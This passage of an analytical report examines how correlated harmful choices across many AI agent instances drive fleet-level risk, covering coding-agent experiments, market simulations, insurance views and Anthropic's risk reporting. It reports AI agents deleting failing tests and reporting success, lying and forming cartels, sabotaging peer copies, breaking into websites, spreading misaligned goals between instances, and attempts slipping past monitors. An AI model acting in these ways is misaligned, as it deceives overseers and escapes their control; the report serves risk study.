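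*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models working through five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million new inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

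Most of the shared failures came from two conditions in the specification, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points lie almost in a line. Using a different language or tool often made no difference. Among pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs written with the same tool. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so the choice of second source can matter a great deal.

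Ron and colleagues also combined the programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group would have averaged fewer than one failure. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would then contain at least two of those programs 31% of the time, and its vote would be wrong on all 419.

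Voting still helped, partly because the other programs outvoted one that failed more than 10,000 times. The experiment used only one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. It therefore doesn't show how often repeated runs of the same agent would produce the same fault, which an evaluator of a single-model fleet needs to know.

### Predicting which models fail together

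A developer may want to choose a second model before testing every candidate on the same tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes to compare how models write. The study collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how different the texts were with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is:

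distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 together. The distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If the texts shared more patterns, the joined text would compress further and the distance would be smaller. The researchers repeated the measurement after scrambling the bytes in each answer, and subtracted the part of the distance that the scrambled texts could explain. The remainder reflects the order of the characters rather than which characters are used. The researchers call this remainder *inferred generative-process diversity*, although it does not measure what happens inside a model.

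The researchers then ran the same models on ten benchmarks, five times per question, and measured how much more often than chance each pair of models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122). The chance-corrected measure was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike.

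Comparing how differently models write could be a quick way to narrow down the candidates, but not to estimate the risk from a particular pair. Greater distance went with less shared failure on all ten benchmarks, but the association was modest and the interval excluded zero on only four. The result also depends on subtracting the scrambled part, because before that step greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. The researchers did not test whether choosing models that write differently makes a group of them more reliable. They name records of agents' tool use as an important next test.

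### What a study of harmful choices would need

All these studies measured errors, and none shows how often different models make the same harmful choice under pressure. A study to measure this would run several models on the same pressure scenarios, with the same tools, instructions and definition of the harmful choice. It would also run each model several times per scenario, because the benefit of a second model depends on both ρ and the between-model correlation. PropensityBench comes close to this design, but its overall scores do not show which scenarios led several models to make the harmful choice.

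The study would have to account for large differences in how often models make harmful choices. In PropensityBench, o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Even if Gemini had used it in every scenario where o3 did, the correlation between their results would be only about 0.18. The researchers should therefore also report how often one model makes the harmful choice in scenarios where the other does. In this example, Gemini's rate would be 100% in the scenarios where o3 used the tool.

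To adjust for shared difficulty, researchers would have to estimate how strongly each scenario tempts models in general. The estimate would have to come from a diverse group of models, or the adjustment could hide a weakness that they all share. Researchers could also hold the strength of the pressure fixed and check whether models still act in the same cases. With more than two models, they should count directly how often all of them act. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations.

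The researchers would also need to check whether the models recognised the same scenarios as tests, since that alone can make their choices correlated. The confidence intervals should allow for the same model appearing in many pairs. The 38 models in the generative-process study form 703 pairs, but those pairs are not independent, so its researchers resampled whole models.

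## From correlation to the risk of a whole fleet

The harmful-choice rate p and the correlation ρ describe how a model behaves across a pool of scenarios. To estimate how much damage a fleet could do, an evaluator also needs to know how often many instances face the same pressure, and how the damage depends on how many of them make the harmful choice.

### The calculation in four steps

1. Estimate how often a shared pressure arises, such as an outage or a change to every instance's instructions.
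2. Estimate how many instances, n, meet it together.
3. Calculate the probability of each possible number of harmful choices, from 0 to n.
4. Estimate the harm at each number.

The results combine into one formula, in which the sum runs over every k from 0 to n:

expected harm per year = events per year × Σ P(k of n instances act) × harm(k)

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by economists in the US Federal Reserve System, uses a similar breakdown for a single agent. It adapts the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan. The expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius" (how much it reaches). A fleet needs the longer formula because 1,000 harmful acts at once may do far more, or far less, than 1,000 times the damage of one.

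A developer can get the frequency of shared pressures from logs of past outages and updates, and the number of exposed instances from deployment records. Both matter as much as the correlation. Suppose 1,000 instances of one model each have a 10% harmful-choice rate, and the correlation ρ is 0.5. If they all face one scenario, the number that make the harmful choice has a standard deviation of 212. If the same instances face ten unrelated scenarios in groups of 100, the standard deviation falls to 67.

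### A fleet of 1,000 instances

When n instances face the same scenario, the share that makes the harmful choice has this variance:

variance of the harmful share = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

This is the variance given earlier for a count of runs, divided by n². As n grows, the 1/n terms disappear and ρp(1 − p) remains. With p at 10% and ρ at 0, the standard deviation of the share is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 instances and 0.03 for a million. With ρ at 0.1, it is about 9.5 percentage points for both. Once correlation accounts for most of the variance, adding instances barely makes the share more predictable.

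The next table shows how likely different numbers of harmful choices are among 1,000 instances with a harmful-choice rate of 10%. The probabilities come from the beta-binomial model, because the variance alone does not determine them. The expected number of harmful choices is 100 in every row.

| ρ | Standard deviation | At least one acts | More than 150 act | More than 500 act | Average number above 150 |
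|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | Almost certain | Less than 1 in a million | Negligible | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 98.7% | 23% | 0.3% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 212 | 53% | 18% | 7.7% | 61 |
| 1 | 300 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 85 |

The probability that more than half the fleet acts rises from 0.3% at a correlation of 0.1 to nearly 8% at a correlation of 0.5. If an evaluator's confidence interval for the correlation ρ covers that range, the plausible values for this probability span at least a factor of 25.

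The limit of 150 is the number of incidents the review team in the opening example could handle in a day. The team is most likely to be overloaded at a correlation of 0.1, because many scenarios then have a rate somewhat above 15%. At a correlation of 1, overload is rarer but each case is much worse. The last column accounts for both frequency and severity by giving the average number of harmful acts left unreviewed, counting 0 when the team can cope. This average rises with the correlation throughout.

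Suppose an outage twice a year leaves all 1,000 programming agents with a broken test. The review team can reverse up to 150 deletions on the same day at no cost, and each deletion beyond that costs $10,000. The expected annual loss is close to zero if the correlation ρ is 0, about $430,000 if it is 0.1, $1.2 million if it is 0.5, and $1.7 million if it is 1. Without a review team, every deletion would cost $10,000, and the expected annual loss would be $2 million whatever the correlation.

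With two outages a year and a correlation of 0.5, there is a 15% chance that more than half the fleet acts in at least one outage. This figure assumes that each outage is a new draw from the pool of scenarios. If the second outage repeats the first, the fleet will probably respond the same way, and the chance is closer to 8%. The model also assumes that instances choose independently within a given scenario, so it does not hold if they influence one another.

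### When correlation lowers the risk

Some kinds of harm take only one act. If one agent publishes a customer database, for example, a second copy adds little to the damage. If 100 instances each have a 1% chance of doing this independently, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If they always choose alike, it is 1%. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance is about 21% at a correlation of 0.1 and 5% at 0.5. Correlation leaves the average number of harmful acts unchanged but concentrates them on fewer occasions, so more occasions pass without any.

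Correlation also lowers the chance of crossing any limit well below the average. In the fleet of 1,000, more than 50 instances are almost certain to act if ρ is 0, but the chance is only 10% if ρ is 1.

The effect reverses when harm requires several failures together, so that correlation raises the risk. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1, where a disaster occurs only if all ten fail. The probability of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

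| How the harm arises | Effect of a higher ρ, with p unchanged |
|---|---|
| One act does all the damage | Lowers the expected harm |
| Each act adds the same damage | Leaves the expected harm unchanged, but makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely |
| Each act beyond a limit does extra damage | Raises the expected harm |
| Damage occurs only if all instances act | Raises the expected harm |

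An evaluator has to know which row applies to tell whether a high correlation is bad. Some fleets belong in several rows. If one instance leaks a database while hundreds of others delete tests, the evaluator should calculate the two harms separately, because each harmful choice has its own p and ρ.

### Why one average correlation can understate the tail

The tail probability is the chance that at least a given share of the fleet acts at the same time. It depends on the full distribution of pₛ, but p and ρ fix only the averages of pₛ and pₛ². The chance that all n instances act, for example, is the average of pₛⁿ.

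*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a different model, in which all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise have independent outcomes. For 1,000 instances with p = 10% and ρ = 0.1, this model gives a 1% chance that all of them make the harmful choice. With the same values, the beta-binomial model gives a 0.3% chance that more than half do, and a chance of less than one in 100 million that more than 900 do. Both models have the same pairwise correlation, so an evaluator who compared only pairs of runs could not tell them apart.

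A *copula* is another way to get from pairs to a whole group. It is a function that combines the separate failure probabilities of several models into a probability for every combination of failures. The most common kind is the *Gaussian copula*. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) fits one to the errors of language models in four steps:

- Estimate how often each model is wrong.
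- Give each model a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and set a threshold so that the score falls below it as often as the model is wrong.
- For each pair of models, find the correlation between hidden scores that reproduces how often both are wrong. Statisticians call this the *tetrachoric correlation*.
- Draw many sets of correlated scores and count how often each combination of errors occurs.

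The same approach gave the prediction that was too low for Chen's 67 models, although the paper presents it as a trustworthy way to model joint errors. The models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The next table compares this share with four predictions.

| Method | Predicted share that all 67 models miss | Observed share divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
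| Gaussian copula with the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results (0.53) | 0.16% | 32 |
| Gaussian copula with the average tetrachoric correlation (0.78) | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% | 2.25 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 2.0 |

The factor of 32 comes from a mistake in an earlier version of Chen's analysis, which put the ordinary correlation, ρ, directly into a Gaussian copula. The copula requires the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher, as in the logistic model. Using that correlation reduces the gap to a factor of 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). An evaluator who made the same mistake would greatly underestimate the tail.

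The remaining gap is smaller but seems real. A Clayton copula, which has *tail dependence*, closed little of it. Tail dependence is the chance that one score is extremely low given that another is, in the limit of ever more extreme scores. It was a possible explanation because a Gaussian copula has none unless the correlation is exactly 1. Chen concludes that there are some problems on which every model fails, and that no copula fitted to pairs can represent such a block of shared failures. The gap grew with the size of the group, from none for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

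Chen found similar gaps on harder mathematics problems and on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63. On multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10. Guessing probably explains much of this difference, since a model that can't work out the answer can still pick the right option.

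Seventeen problems is a small number, and a few faulty answer keys would look the same as problems that no model can solve. The study also measured wrong answers from different models, not harmful choices by copies of one model. For copies of one model, the equivalent of Chen's shared block would be a set of scenarios in which pₛ is close to 1. No published study shows how common such scenarios are for harmful choices.

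An evaluator can directly count the scenarios in which nearly all runs were harmful. If there are 2 among 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for their share of the pool is 0.2% to 7%. If there are none, the share could still be as high as 3%. The 0.3% in the table for 1,000 instances therefore depends almost entirely on the beta distribution. To support it from data alone, the evaluator would need about 1,000 scenarios with no such case.

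### Language models in a simulated market

There is little direct evidence on the effects of correlated decisions, and the most detailed studies come from finance. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade and then let them trade in a simulated market. Their formula for the variance of the average action is the same as the one given above for the harmful share, except that the variance of a single trader's action replaces p(1 − p).

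The researchers first gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility, and the views of analysts. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the price gap and correlated the remainders. The variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models they averaged, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a developer made no clear difference. Both findings rest on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations would provide. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removes some of the random variation, so single answers would probably be less correlated.

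In the market simulation, copies of one model traded a single share alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Ross and colleagues found that the average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily as models replaced noise traders. When all the traders were models, the gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Because the models had accurate information, acting alike moved the price to the true value faster.

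The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary in every round, claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average error rose with the number of models and reached five to seven times its level in a market with noise traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value with neutral commentary, but with the false commentary only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders did, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

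The experiment shows that a shared source can mislead a whole group of copies, but it does not show how much of the damage came from their similarity. Each trader also read an instruction in the commentary to use the lower estimate, so each would have traded badly even alone. Giving different traders equally convincing false claims in opposite directions would help separate the effect of the commentary from the effect of similarity. The simulation had one share, simple pricing rules, and only three to five repetitions per condition. Ross and colleagues did not test how the results change with the number of traders, and leave open whether the pattern holds in other fields.

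### Synchronised selling

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used the correlation from Ross and colleagues in a larger simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. They hold 20 large American shares, whose underlying returns Kohli drew from real data for 1990 to 2022. An agent's view of each share depends partly on its model provider and partly on its client. Separate automatic rules trigger sales when prices become volatile or a client's losses pass a limit.

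At today's chatbot market shares, with one provider holding about 80% of use, the average correlation between two agents' views is 0.49. However many clients there are, their views vary only as much as those of about two independent investors. If the clients were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because views are also correlated across providers.

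Kohli measures a crash as the five-day market fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. The fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5%, and 2.2% at 15%. It did not rise when more agents shared a provider. Replacing today's providers with ten equal ones changed it by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. It shrank by 63% when the automatic rules were changed to spread each sale over five days, give clients different selling limits, and cap the agents' share of trading when that share became unusually large.

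A shared opinion mostly makes agents sell one company's shares to buy another's, which hardly moves the market as a whole, while the automatic rules make them sell everything at once. So in any fleet, the correlation between instances' opinions may be a poor measure of the risk if a different shared mechanism triggers the harmful act.

Having several providers did help when one of them made an error. A false signal lowered the market by 1.05% when it went to a provider that served 80% of agents, compared with 0.19% when it went to one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached all providers, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee conclude from their mathematical models that reducing the shared risk requires limiting dependence on any single model. Kohli's results support this when one model is faulty, but not when common rules trigger selling. Neither study settles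 the question, because Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are only illustrative and Kohli's agents are simulated.

The same correlated selling could make a crash worse or slightly milder. When Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008, the lowest point was 1.5 points higher than without agents, because the agents had sold early and started buying again before the market bottomed.

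Kohli also tested which measurements could forecast selling in 240 simulated economies. The correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the differences in later crash risk. An index that combined the variability of total trading, market volatility, and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%. The economies differed in how much the agents owned and how easily their trades moved prices, and the correlation measures neither. For the same reason, the four-step calculation needs the number of exposed instances and the harm at each number as well as ρ.

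### Measuring correlation from totals

One of Kohli's results lets an evaluator estimate a correlation without seeing individual decisions. Rescale each agent's action so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let S be the sum over N agents. The earlier formula for the variance of a count, with each action's variance set to 1, then gives:

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

For harmful choices, the operator only has to count how many of the n exposed instances acted in each event. If K is that number, S is (K − np)/√[p(1 − p)], and the correlation is:

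ρ = (average of S² − n) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose 1,000 instances, each with a harmful-choice rate of 10%, face many shared events, and the number that choose harmfully has a standard deviation of 95.3 across events. The average of S² is then about 100,900, and ρ is 99,900/999,000, or 0.1.

Several companies could use this method to measure the correlation across all their fleets while sharing only totals. Kohli adds random noise to each total to protect individual clients, then subtracts the known variance of the noise. In a simulation with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise typically changed the estimated effective number by 0.2%.

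Sampling error is a bigger problem for rare events. If the totals follow a bell curve, the relative error of the effective number is about √(2/T) after T independent observations. This is 5% for 750 days of trading, but 32% for 20 outages. The totals of harmful choices are usually far from a bell curve, which makes the estimate even less reliable. Totals from a live fleet also reflect any influence the instances have on each other.

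### What insurers have measured

Insurers face the same problem when many customers rely on one AI model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price losses that hit many customers because one AI provider failed. Insurers call the risk of such linked losses *accumulation risk*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes it as low for now, or manageable by excluding some losses from cover, but also as the most uncertain part of the price. The paper predicts that the risk will grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers.

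Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured one part of this risk for the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. They looked at three ways in which separate companies could end up with similar errors:

- **Same data, different methods.** The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict house prices in California. All pairs had positively correlated errors, and three methods had correlations above 0.7 with one another. When they adapted eight language models to classify financial news, correlations were more widespread than among image models.
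- **Same data and method, different inputs.** They trained eight models on the house prices, each without one of the inputs. The errors were moderately to strongly correlated, most of all when the models still shared the most informative inputs, location and income.
- **Same underlying model, different tasks.** They adapted the same set of pre-trained models to several tasks. A model that led to many errors on one image task tended to do so on the others. The pattern was weaker for text when the tasks were very different.

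The last result concerns a different kind of correlation from ρ. It shows that two companies' systems will both tend to have high error rates if they build on a poor model, not that they will fail on the same day. This matters to an insurer that covers both, because it could underestimate p for many customers at once.

Li, Sarna and Lin write of "aggregated risks", but they did not calculate any losses. Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* describes the company's research as quantifying how correlations can amplify systemic failures, but these experiments did not go that far. The researchers used small samples, did not try to make the models accurate, and note that their conclusions apply only to the models and datasets they tested. To turn their correlations into a distribution of losses, an insurer would need the other parts of the four-step calculation, including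 how many customers a fault reaches and what each failure costs.

Real losses so far provide little data for estimating the risk to a whole fleet. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports few clearly confirmed losses from AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems is also limited. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says AI catastrophes have been too rare to estimate tail dependence directly, and suggests using cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers, and faulty model updates as substitutes. These can show how often a shared fault occurs and how many customers it reaches, but not how many agents would make a harmful choice in response.

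## Reporting the measure and using it in deployment decisions

An insurer, a regulator or a manager can use a correlation only if they know which fleet it describes and how the evaluator obtained it. The table lists what an evaluator should report, with an example of 1,000 programming agents that meet a broken test.

| What to report | Example (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Pressure | A test that no correct program can pass, with one hour left |
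| Harmful choice, defined before the first run | The agent deletes the test and reports success |
| What the runs of one scenario share | Instructions, files and tools. Only random sampling varies, at the fleet's temperature |
| Size of the isolated arm | 200 scenarios, drawn at random from a pool of 2,000, with 5 runs each |
| Harmful-choice rate, p | 10% (95% interval 7% to 13%) |
| Correlation, ρ | 0.50 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.62) |
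| Scenarios with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 harmful runs | 158, 16, 9, 7, 5 and 5 |
| Invented-choices arm | 4%, 11% and 45% act when 0%, 50% and 100% of their peers did |
| Communicating arm | 16% act. The correlation within groups of 20 that face the same scenario is 0.30 |
| Isolated arm with a line that reveals the test | p is 9% and ρ is 0.47 |
| Tail probability: more than 500 of 1,000 isolated instances act in one shared event | 7.7% under the beta-binomial model (4% to 12% across the intervals for p and ρ) |
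| Not tested | Other pressures, and connected groups of more than 20 |

Readers can use the counts by scenario to check that there were 100 harmful runs out of 1,000 and that the formula based on MSB and MSW gives a ρ of 0.50. They can also try another model of the tail, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, which gives a tail probability of 5% instead of 7.7%.

The two arms with peers show that instances in this example follow one another, so the 7.7% does not apply to a fleet whose members can read one another's work. The evaluator should therefore not publish the isolated results alone, and should state that it has no estimate for 1,000 connected instances. If no isolated run is harmful, the evaluator should leave ρ blank and give the upper limit on p that holds for every ρ, which is 1.5% for 200 scenarios.

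### What developers publish now

Developers rarely publish this much. None of the nine documents Kaur reviewed gave the correlation between repeated responses. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, claims that tests with several agents are almost as rare. He names only two examples in *system cards*, the documents developers release with a new model. They are a set of basic multi-agent capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI agents run competing businesses.

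Kaur looked at repeated responses, not multi-agent tests, so the claim about system cards rests mainly on Anderson's own reading. His broader statement, that current evaluations fail to measure how agents tend to behave in groups, is too strong, because one multi-agent test measured a harmful tendency and helped the developer remove it. By his own account, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular kinds of training, and it disappeared when Anthropic left them out for Opus 4.8.

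Developers also run multi-agent tests that they publish elsewhere. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had orders to translate the same program into a different language, without knowing at first that the others existed. The researchers ran it 120 times per model. Copies of every model began to sabotage one another, such as by disabling accounts or killing competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The experiment resembles a communicating arm, but it has no isolated arm because the pressure comes from the other agents.

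Anthropic also describes individual agents as "low variance" and warns that when one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. The evidence comes from harmless choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents chosen at random from that run therefore had at least a 35% chance of having picked the same name, although they could have picked almost anything. This is a single run, and it is weak evidence about decisions to break a rule. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because their contexts will differ.

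### The August 2026 Risk Report

A day after that research appeared, Anthropic released its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic (2026) says on its Responsible Scaling Policy page that such reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings for misalignment are given in words. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate for high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

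The report defines risk as the total expected harm that remains despite safeguards. It splits this into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Correlation between agents' decisions could affect the last two terms. When many instances act at once, the total harm may differ from the sum of the individual harms, and reviewers may stop a smaller fraction of it.

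The report also separates *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. A model with context-dependent misalignment could have a very low p and a ρ close to 1, like the all-or-nothing model but misbehaving less often. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the context might be one in which the model has a lot to gain.

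One of the report's arguments depends on how alike the instances are. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the argument is that a model trying to cause serious but reversible harm from inside the company would probably make many attempts. Many of these would reach monitored systems, monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff could then limit the damage.

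If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each of 20 attempts, it will catch at least one about 99% of the time. But if it always detects a fifth of the possible methods and never detects the rest, and all 20 attempts use the same method, it will catch them only 20% of the time. The attempts may also come within minutes of one another, leaving no time to act on the first detection. An argument that relies on catching one attempt in time to stop the others therefore needs evidence that attempts would differ in method and timing.

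thezvi is sceptical of it for another reason. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. Anderson calls the report generally thoughtful and its ratings of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failures.

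### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

Even a careful test before release measures only how the instances behave at the start of deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that harmful aims could spread through a fleet later. An instance with mostly benign motives might adopt a harmful long-term goal in a rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious task with access to large resources. Tests would probably miss this because the situation would not arise in them. An instance that adopted such a goal would have a reason to pass it on, since other instances could help achieve it.

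The goal could spread through shared code, memory files or the internet. An instance might also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and alter the instructions that other instances receive. As an example of a trait that spread during deployment, the post cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X.

Redwood Research considers the spread of a harmful goal during deployment the most plausible near-term route to a model whose instances consistently work against their developer, though still quite unlikely with current models. The alternative is that a model acquires such a goal in training and hides it through every audit. Spread during deployment requires less skill from the model because the goal need not exist when the audits take place.

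Of the five companies' documents that the post discusses, only Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview addresses the problem. Its assessment relies largely on the model's limited ability to plan and act unnoticed. Redwood Research agrees with that assessment for now but expects this limitation to disappear soon. Redwood also objects that the document's overall conclusions omit the threat. It wants Anthropic to treat spread between instances as a separate risk pathway and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment.

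The eight pathways in the August report still do not include spread between instances, although one of them, an unauthorised deployment that persists inside the company, is similar. According to the LessWrong summary, Anthropic also considers it highly unlikely that a model would become pervasively misaligned in deployment without showing the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research disagrees mainly on this point, and expects the behaviour to start in a few instances and become pervasive only by spreading.

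Evidence from past deployments cannot settle whether misaligned behaviour will spread. If earlier models never spread it, a similar model probably won't either, but Redwood Research points out that this argument weakens as models become more capable. The August report describes a mild case of spread. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai, several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looked harmless but would cause misalignment. One agent was uneasy about helping to evade safety monitoring, decided to stop looking for new techniques, and wrote this in the notebook, and other agents followed. The automated scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone wondered about the slow progress and opened the notebook. The agents had no harmful long-term goal, and the first one explained itself openly, but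 the case shows that a decision can spread between instances through a shared file without affecting the usual measurements.

A simple epidemic model shows why a low p would not rule this out. Suppose one in 10,000 instances develops a harmful goal unprompted. A test with 1,000 independent runs would miss it 90% of the time. In a fleet of 100,000, about ten instances would start with the goal. If each affected instance passes it to 0.5 others on average, about 20 end up with it. If each passes it to 0.9 others, about 100 do. If the average is above 1, the goal can keep spreading until it reaches much of the fleet. An evaluator could estimate this average by planting a harmless but recognisable habit in one instance and counting how many others pick it up. The estimate would be rough, because a harmful goal might spread more or less easily than the habit.

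### Decisions the number can change

A developer can use p and ρ to decide how many instances should share an environment. In the earlier invented example, p is 10%, ρ is 0.5 and instances do not influence one another. If all 1,000 instances depend on one code repository and a fault there puts them in the same scenario, the chance that more than 500 act is 7.7%. If the developer splits them into ten groups of 100 and each group faces an unrelated scenario, the chance that more than 500 act in total falls to about one in 100,000. But the chance that more than half the instances in at least one group act is 55%. The split makes sense if the developer can cope with 100 harmful acts but not 500. It does not help against a pressure that reaches all ten groups at once, such as an announcement that the model will be retired.

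The correlation also affects how fast a rollout should grow. If a developer starts with 100 instances and plans to expand if nothing goes wrong, a single outage with a ρ of 0.5 provides only as much information as two independent instances would, and 1,000 instances would provide hardly more. The developer would have to wait for 38 outages, or 19 years at two a year, to have a 95% chance of seeing one in which more than half the fleet acts. The conditions for expansion should therefore specify how many different shared events the fleet must have handled without a problem, and the developer will have to simulate most of them.

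When one instance makes the harmful choice, the developer must decide whether to halt the rest. Suppose the harmful choice is a deletion that costs $10,000, 500 instances have yet to decide, and halting them costs $1 million. Halting costs less than the expected deletions if each remaining instance has more than a 20% chance of deleting. A developer who ignored correlation would keep using p as that chance, so with a p of 10% they would never halt.

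Under the beta-binomial model, the answer depends on how many instances have already chosen harmlessly in the same event:

| Decisions so far, one of them harmful | Chance that the next instance acts | Halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | Yes |
| 4 | 22% | Yes |
| 5 | 18% | No |
| 10 | 10% | No |

A halting rule that counts only incidents would give the same result for all four rows, so the developer needs a record of every decision, including the harmless ones. If the instances can influence one another, the developer should halt them sooner and also freeze their shared files, because a restarted instance could read those files and resume the behaviour.

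The monitor must also be working. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Anthropic's classifier for screening contractors' conversations for biological risks did not run for about eleven months. A setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logs, so nobody received an alert. The commentary recommends periodically sending known violations through a monitor to check that it responds.

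A second model is worth running only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. In the earlier example with two outages a year, a second model that lowered the fleet's average correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 would save roughly $770,000 a year. If it cost $1 million a year, the developer would do better to hire more reviewers. Gradient Institute notes that diversity may also make individual agents somewhat less consistent or efficient. The case for a second model is stronger for monitors, which Anderson thinks should always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family.

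### Objections to using it as a target

Developers want agents to behave consistently, and they can have consistent good behaviour without a high ρ. If an agent refuses to delete the test in every run, all its instances agree, p is 0, and there is no correlation to report. Wanting consistency conflicts with wanting a low ρ only when some harmful choices remain, because failures that cluster are easier to repair but worse for a fleet. The measure counts similarity as a danger, but similarity can also help. In the market simulation by Ross and colleagues, similar traders moved prices closer to the true value as long as their information was accurate.

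A developer could also lower ρ without making the model any safer. Suppose the developer adds randomness to the all-or-nothing model, so that it makes the harmful choice with probability 55% in the dangerous tenth of scenarios and 5% in the others. The harmful-choice rate is still 10%, but ρ falls from 1 to 0.25. In a dangerous scenario, about 550 of 1,000 instances still act, so the chance that more than half the fleet acts remains 10%. In the other scenarios, about 50 instances now act, where none did before. If a single act is enough to leak a database, the chance of a leak per event rises from 10% to nearly 100%.

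Adding enough randomness to turn the model into the steady one would help where harm requires many acts at once. A developer should therefore never treat a lower ρ as an improvement without also checking p, the counts by scenario and the tail probability.

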